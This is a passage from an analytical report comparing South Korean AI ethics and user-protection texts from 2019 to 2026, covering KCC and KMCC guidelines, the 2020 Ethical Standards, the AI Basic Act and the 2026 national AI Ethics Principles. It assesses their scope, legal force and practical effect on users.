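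Some requirements go further than the KCC's text. Accountability includes making clear who is responsible among designers and developers, service providers and users, whereas the 2019 principles refer only to shared responsibility. Data management covers data quality and bias, which the KCC's summary leaves out. Providers also have to tell people in advance that a product uses AI and what risks it may carry, even if the effect on them is not significant.

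Under the 2020 Ethical Standards, a telecoms operator that refuses a customer a phone on instalments, as in the earlier example, should have disclosed beforehand that an AI system would score the application, and somebody identifiable should be responsible for the result. But the customer would have no better claim to the reasons for the refusal. The Standards ask for an effort to reach a level of explainability that suits the situation, after weighing other principles. They have no equivalent of the 2019 duty to be able to explain the main factors once a service has harmed a basic right.

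The Standards acknowledge that their requirements can conflict, but do not rank them. Suppose the operator wants to check whether its system treats disabled applicants worse. The diversity requirement favours the check, but the check needs data on disability. The operator may have collected that data for another purpose, in which case the data requirement rules out using it. The Standards recommend that the people affected by the system take part in discussing a compromise. This is sensible, but in practice the operator would probably decide alone, as under the KCC's text, because nobody has the job of convening the discussion.

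### Explicit support for self-regulation

Park and colleagues consider the principles and requirements fairly conventional by international standards, but they find the preamble's aim of creating a "self-regulatory environment" distinctive. This environment is meant not to constrain AI research or industrial growth, or to unfairly burden companies pursuing legitimate profit. They read this aim as a policy of promoting first and regulating later.

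In its release, the MSIT called the Standards a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than a binding law or guideline. It argued that a flexible text respects companies' autonomy and can keep up with changes in technology and society. The ministry intended the Standards as a base for more detailed rules in particular fields, and planned separate checklists for developers, suppliers and users, along with courses on AI ethics. The checklists would make a company's duties clearer than the 2019 principles do.

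The argument for flexibility is reasonable for a first text, but a text can be flexible without making a promise about profits. A company that objects to an expensive test for bias can point to the preamble and call the cost an unfair burden. The KCC's reservation for companies' legitimate interests is narrower because it applies only to the duty to prepare information.

The ministry's priorities were the same a few weeks later, during a public controversy over Iruda, a Korean AI chatbot. Koo quotes the ministry's purpose for the February 2021 seminar, which included ensuring that ethical issues "do not hinder the development of AI technology and industry".

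### The three documents compared

| | PACT guidelines (2018) | 2019 principles | 2020 Ethical Standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | MSIT, National Information Society Agency, Information Culture Forum | KCC and KISDI | All relevant ministries; MSIT and KISDI prepared the text |
| Scope | Intelligent information technologies | Intelligent information services, with a focus on protecting users | Development and use of AI in every field |
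| Addressees | Developers, providers, users | Government, companies, users | Government and public bodies, developers, suppliers, users |
| Values | Publicness, accountability, controllability, transparency | People-centred service, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety, non-discrimination, participation, privacy and data governance | Humanity, with three principles and ten requirements |
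| Legal status | Ethics guidelines; the four values later entered a statute | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Only the 2019 principles make participation in user policy a separate principle. The nearest passage in the 2020 Ethical Standards is the solidarity requirement, which calls for fair opportunities for different groups to take part throughout the life cycle of AI. That could include a say in how a company designs a system, which the KCC's principle does not cover. But the requirement is not about policy, and it does not require public bodies to open a regular channel for participation. Participation is not one of PACT's four values either, though individual guidelines under them may touch on it.

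The difference is consistent with the issuers' roles. The KCC regulated companies on behalf of their users, so it had reason to ask users what they wanted from policy. The MSIT also had an industry to promote. Unfortunately, the most distinctive of the seven principles depended on a council with no known results.

### The standing of the 2019 principles

In their history of Korean AI governance, Park and colleagues mention the KCC's text only in a single footnote. They describe the PACT guidelines as Korea's first official AI ethics principles and the December 2019 strategy as the first government initiative specifically on AI's social impact.

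The claim for PACT fits the dates, since the guidelines came out in 2018. The claim for the strategy is harder to defend, because a government commission had published seven principles on the social effects of AI services five weeks earlier. Those principles covered discrimination, harm to basic rights and unequal access, and they had the specific content that the strategy lacked by Park and colleagues' own account. The footnote dates them only to "around that time", which obscures that they came before the strategy.

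The ranking makes more sense as a judgement of reach. The KCC could speak only for itself and the services it oversaw, whereas the strategy committed every ministry, gave the presidential committee a new role as a national AI body and led directly to the 2020 Ethical Standards. In its release on those standards, the MSIT names the OECD recommendation and the European Union's work as background but omits the KCC's principles. The principles probably still had some influence on the standards, because KISDI worked on both texts and the research group reviewed Korean as well as foreign principles. Shin & Kim presented the 2020 draft to clients as following the KCC's text a year later.

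Only the PACT principles are known to have entered a statute. Park and colleagues note that Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, from June 2020, incorporates their content. This is unsurprising, since the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the act and had helped to write PACT. The 2020 Ethical Standards came six months after the act, too late to be included.

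Article 63 of the act covers the protection of users' rights and interests, which was also the theme of the KCC's principles. The principles were early enough to have influenced it, but the shared subject is the only connection between the article and the 2019 text, and it is not evidence of borrowing. The act also has articles on privacy by design and on assessing the social impact of intelligent information services, but these ideas were common by 2020 and could have come from many places.

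## From general principles to rules for particular AI services, 2021 to 2026

On 14 December 2020, nine days before the MSIT presented the 2020 Ethical Standards, the KCC announced its next text on AI, which would cover only one kind of service, algorithms that recommend content.

### The recommender principles

Koo's *KCC to Establish Principles for AI Algorithm Transparency* reports the KCC's reasons. There had been repeated reports of AI discriminating against Black people and women, and legislators abroad were discussing laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act. The KCC wanted experts to write a draft based on Korean and foreign cases, and then to discuss it with civic groups, industry and academics. Companies would apply the principles voluntarily.

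The draft principles for AI recommendation services had a working title about "enhancing transparency". By the public forum of 20 May 2021, the title was about protecting users, which suits the final text better because transparency is only one part of it. The draft applied to recommendation services in the media sector, according to Cha's *KCC to Hold Forum on User Protection Principles for AI Recommendation Services*. A council of experts from universities, industry, research institutes and the legal profession had been preparing it since December. The forum's participants included a policy manager from the telecoms company KT, a director of the internet companies' association and the secretaries general of a civic coalition and a consumer federation.

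This was an improvement on 2019, when no consumer organisation was on record as taking part. But Cha does not list civic groups among the council's members, so they probably joined late and commented on a draft that others had written.

The KCC announced the final text in June 2021 and published a guidebook to it with KISDI in April 2022. The three core principles are transparency, fairness and accountability, as Cha reported in *KCC Publishes Guidebook on User Protection Principles for AI-Based Media Recommendations*. Five implementing principles describe what companies should do about them. For a streaming app that picks the next video, they might mean the following in practice:

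- *Disclosure of information*: The app tells users that a system chooses the videos, and roughly what it considers, such as viewing history.
- *Users' right to choose*: Users can change how the app recommends videos, or turn personal recommendations off.
- *Self-verification*: The company checks its own system, for instance for bias against certain groups or makers of videos.
- *Complaints and disputes*: A user who objects to the recommendations can complain and get an answer.
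- *Internal rules*: The company writes down how it will do all this and who is responsible.

The right to choose is the largest addition to the 2019 principles. It is harder to determine how much choice a company must offer, since even an off switch hidden in a menu gives users a choice. Kakao's news service Daum gave users more choice than that. After a redesign, they could see stories in order of publication, in a personalised order or in an order that favours in-depth reading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithm Transparently Disclosed... Kakao Publishes ‘Tech Ethics’*. Kakao also reported that the redesign had made the news it offered more diverse. There is no known link between the redesign and the KCC's text.

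Koo and Cha do not mention the 2019 principles, so it is uncertain whether the recommender principles cite them. The core recommender principles match three of the seven 2019 principles fairly closely, with fairness in place of non-discrimination, but have no headings for safety, privacy or participation in policy. The new text therefore covers fewer services and subjects, but it is more demanding where it applies. The 2019 duty to prepare information applies only where the effect on the user is significant, which would exclude most song and video recommendations, whereas the recommender principles apply to the services that make them.

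The 2019 principles, the recommender principles and the guidebook were all still voluntary. The KCC planned to send the guidebook to companies and recommend that they comply. It also planned to issue voluntary implementation guidelines within the year, with specific measures and examples.

The commission used the same format for virtual worlds in November 2023. It announced six basic principles for protecting metaverse users and a draft code of practice, which the law firm Hwawoo said came from a panel of about thirty experts that had worked since January 2022.

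### The generative AI guidelines of February 2025

The clearest successor to the 2019 principles is the KCC's Guidelines for the Protection of Users of Generative AI Services (생성형 인공지능 서비스 이용자 보호 가이드라인), which the commission adopted on 28 February 2025 and which took effect on 28 March. The guidelines name the 2019 principles as their 기조, or keynote, and list the 2020 Ethical Standards and the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI only as further references.

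KISDI and AI experts researched past cases of harm and the practices of major services. The KCC then held meetings with companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCC Announces 'Generative AI User Protection Guidelines'... Effective from Next Month 28*. The KCC presented the main contents of the guidelines at an academic conference in September 2024. The article does not mention any consultation with users.

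The guidelines address developers of foundation models (the large general models on which others build products) and companies that offer services using such models. They assign no duties to government or users, whom the 2019 principles also addressed. They define users as people who use or intend to use a generative AI service, and anyone who distributes or consumes the content. A person who appears in someone else's deepfake is not a user under this definition, but the section on personality rights covers harm to other people.

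Four basic principles replace the seven. Services should:

- protect human dignity and rights, and let people control and supervise them appropriately;
- explain how they work, their results and their effects in terms users can understand;
- operate safely and resist malicious use;
- avoid discriminatory or unfair results for users.

Human control is a new principle. Accountability, privacy and participation are no longer basic principles, although parts of them return among the six methods of implementation. The matches in the last column below are approximate and do not come from the KCC.

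| Method | Main tasks for companies | Nearest 2019 principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting personality rights, such as privacy and reputation | Developers try to detect and control violations; providers try to set up monitoring or a way to report them | People-centred service |
| Informing users about how AI reaches its results | Providers disclose that AI made the content and give basic information about the process | Transparency and explainability |
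| Respecting diversity | Companies reduce bias as far as is technically feasible and set their own standards; providers handle reports of bias | Non-discrimination |
| Managing input data | Providers give notice before they train AI on users' data, and let users agree or refuse | Privacy and data governance |
| Responsibility and participation | Providers define their own and users' responsibilities, and watch for harm that users may not notice | Accountability |
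| Sound distribution of content | Providers check prompts and outputs, and try to keep harmful content away from minors | Safety |

In the fifth method, participation concerns responsibility for generated content. It gives users no way to influence public policy, so it has little in common with the 2019 principle of the same name.

The guidelines are much easier to apply than the 2019 text because each method comes with examples from existing services. A company can show that AI made a picture by adding a visible watermark or an invisible one that a separate tool detects. To reduce bias, it can run tests in several scenarios before launch and put a simple report form where users will find it. Outsiders can also check whether a company uses several of these methods, for example by looking for a button in a chatbot for reporting biased answers.

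However, the KCC weakened its guidance on explanations. The 2025 methods omit the 2019 duty to be able to explain the main factors once a service has harmed somebody's basic rights. They include explaining a result to a customer who asks only as an example of what a company *can* do, within the limits of its legitimate interests. Part of the reason may be that it is much harder to identify the main factors behind a paragraph of generated text than behind a credit score. But this difficulty does not justify dropping the duty for every generative service, including those that help make decisions about people.

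The choice over training data is also limited. The method requires a procedure for agreeing or refusing, but one example covers companies that only notify users, where current law allows this. Such a company should make the notice clear, but a user who objects may have no option except to stop using the service.

Under the sixth method, providers are to review whether users' prompts and the resulting content meet moral and ethical standards. Filtering out requests for sexual images of children is plainly right, and the law already requires providers to deal with much illegal content. But "moral and ethical standards" is a vague test to apply to private conversations, and the guidelines do not explain how to reconcile the review with users' privacy.

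The KCC reasoned that users of generative AI may bear more responsibility than users of older services because they shape the results more. It also concluded that companies could not leave the blame to users alone, because companies know far more about the technology. This account is more useful than the 2019 principle of shared responsibility, though each company still sets the division of responsibility in its own terms of service.

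### Plans for a binding act

The KCC's plan for 2025 also proposed an AI User Protection Act, with duties that varied by type of AI, an evaluation of companies' efforts to protect users, and a way to resolve disputes. Shin & Kim's *KCC Announces its 2025 Action Plan* (2025) contrasts the proposed act with the AI Basic Act, which it describes as focused on growing the industry. It also suggests that the generative AI guidelines could become binding rules if users needed stronger protection.

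Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote in *South Korea Trends and Developments* that the draft guidelines focused partly on making training data more transparent. The methods in the final guidelines cover the use of customers' own inputs for training but contain no general duty to disclose what a model was trained on, so BSA's 2019 request for documented data again went unmet.

The proposed act seems not to have passed by early 2026, when the regulator was still working out how much it could do with older laws.

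### The KMCC and its guide to existing law

In October 2025 the government of Lee Jae-myung replaced the KCC with the KMCC, whose Korean name, 방송미디어통신위원회, adds "media" to the old one. English-language newspapers also call it the Broadcasting, Media and Telecommunications Commission. The change had a limited effect on AI policy. The new commission kept working with KISDI, and its first major publication on AI users completed a project begun under the KCC in March 2025.

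The guide of 20 January 2026 explains how the Telecommunications Business Act and the Network Act apply to AI services. It classifies AI services as value-added telecommunications services, a category that also includes video streaming and online platforms, according to MLex's *AI service providers get legal guide on telecommunications laws in South Korea* (2026). Providers must not harm users' interests and must tell users about important matters. Lee reported for Digital Today that the guide also covers compensation for users and the protection of children and adolescents.

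The rules on illegal and harmful content were harder to apply because they depend on "distribution". Somebody who posts a defamatory text on a public forum distributes it, but a chatbot that writes the same text for one person less clearly does so. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Publishes User Protection Law Guide*, the answer may depend on how people use a service. MLex summarises the guide more firmly, with providers taking the necessary steps to prevent distribution.

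The guide creates no new duties, but the duties it describes are binding. The Telecommunications Business Act has articles on prohibited acts, investigations, corrective measures and penalty surcharges, whereas companies that ignored the 2019 principles faced no comparable penalties. According to Ko and colleagues, the maximum surcharge for companies that force customers to use their in-app payment systems was 3% of relevant revenue in early 2025, and the KCC wanted to raise it to 6%. Shin & Kim noted that the commission had also used the act against companies that were unclear about fees or exaggerated the benefits of paid memberships.

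However, the binding rules are narrower than the 2019 principles. A chatbot provider that hides the price of a subscription clearly breaks them, but it is less clear whether they cover a provider whose system gives worse answers to older people, even though the 2019 non-discrimination principle clearly does.

According to Shin & Kim, the Telecommunications Business Act bars operators from unfairly varying phone subsidies by region, age or physical condition. This rule may not help the customer whose telecoms operator refuses a phone on instalments, because an instalment plan is not a subsidy. The customer might instead argue that automated scoring was an important matter the operator should have disclosed. Both arguments are uncertain, but the regulator could at least investigate them.

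The KMCC has since gone beyond general guidance. In May 2026 it published a guide for online subscription services, again under the Telecommunications Business Act, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *First Policy Guide for Online Subscription-Based Service Providers Published*. The guide presumably covers paid AI services. In its latest known step on AI, on 26 June, the KMCC held the first full meeting of a council on AI crime, with members from ten ministries and agencies, including the police, the MSIT and the privacy regulator. Shin & Kim told clients three days later that the council's draft plan covers deepfake sexual exploitation, false advertising and financial fraud, with measures ranging from prevention to recovery for victims.

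### Users under the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, two days after the KMCC's guide. It imposes duties on "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products or services on other firms' AI. Shin & Kim's examples are OpenAI for the first group and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company with an AI writing service, for the second. Someone who only uses AI output in their own content, such as a film-maker using OpenAI's video generator Sora, counts as a user and does not have these duties.

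For users, the most visible effect is labelling. The KCC's voluntary 2025 guidelines let companies choose how to disclose that AI had made something. They also quoted a forthcoming provision of the act, which now requires providers of generative AI to notify users in advance and mark the results as AI-generated.

The act also made ethics principles a formal part of national policy. Article 27 is the legal basis for the national AI Ethics Principles, which the MSIT and KISDI completed in August 2026. The KCC's principles never had a basis in statute.

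### The national AI Ethics Principles of August 2026

The MSIT and KISDI started work in December 2025 and released a draft at the end of May 2026. The draft continued the approach of the 2020 Ethical Standards and had six principles, none of them called accountability, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*. The public had until 8 July to respond, about two weeks longer than in 2020. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* reported that the ministry received 153 opinions from industry, civil society, academics and the public.

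The final text is dated 21 August and was announced three days later. Its three values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles under them are human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Accountability was added after the draft. It includes identifying who is responsible when something goes wrong and, unlike the 2019 principles, ensuring effective relief for those harmed.

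Participation also returned, under fairness and inclusiveness: everybody involved in AI should recognise that all stakeholders have a right to take part in discussions about its development and use. This is broader than the 2019 principle, which concerned user policy. But it calls only for an effort to guarantee the right, which is less specific than the earlier duty on public bodies to create regular channels for participation.

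The PACT guidelines and the 2019 principles had already addressed users, although Money Today's headline was that users, too, were now "responsible parties". The new detail is in an annex, which gives separate roles to suppliers, users, and government and society under each principle. For example, users should check AI output before relying on it, avoid bypassing safety features and, depending on the context, tell others when they share something made with AI.

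The definitions are also better. A "user" can be an organisation that uses AI in its work, and an "affected person" is anyone whose rights or opportunities the AI may affect. This makes it clear that an employer that uses AI to filter job applications is a user with responsibilities, and that the applicant is an affected person.

The annex would also help the customer who was refused an instalment plan. It says that when AI plays a part in a decision that seriously affects a person's rights, duties or opportunities, the supplier should let that person understand the criteria and main grounds and provide a way to request an explanation. Unlike under the 2019 principles, the customer would not first have to show harm to a basic right. These are the document's most useful passages for users, but the annex is only explanatory and states that it should not be read as widening the principles or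 adding duties. The document as a whole has no legal force.

The main criticism in August was that the principles lacked force. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that they were a declaration of what the government considers important, with no sanctions for ignoring them. Choi wanted industries and companies to write concrete codes for their own services, because ethical problems differ so much between uses of AI. An unnamed industry official expected little practical effect, since companies already had to do most of what the principles covered.

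The official's point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the principles do not require companies to publish any evidence that they explain serious decisions and compensate people for harm. If companies already do both, publishing some evidence would be a small burden. Choi's criticism is stronger, but it supports adding sector rules and does not show that a general text is useless.

The government argues that developers, providers, users, public bodies and civil society need a common reference, even a non-binding one. Ministries can then base standards for their own fields on the same values. The MSIT also plans a guide with worked cases, checklists for particular sectors and teaching materials. This division of labour is reasonable if the detailed texts appear, and by 2026 Korea had enough overlapping AI principles to make a shared base attractive.

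No known decision has repealed the KCC's 2019 principles, but standards and guidelines in every field are now supposed to build on the 2026 text, whose main body mentions neither those principles nor the 2020 Ethical Standards. The generative AI guidelines, which still name the 2019 principles as their keynote, are due for their first review by 28 March 2027. The KMCC will then have to decide whether to keep that reference.
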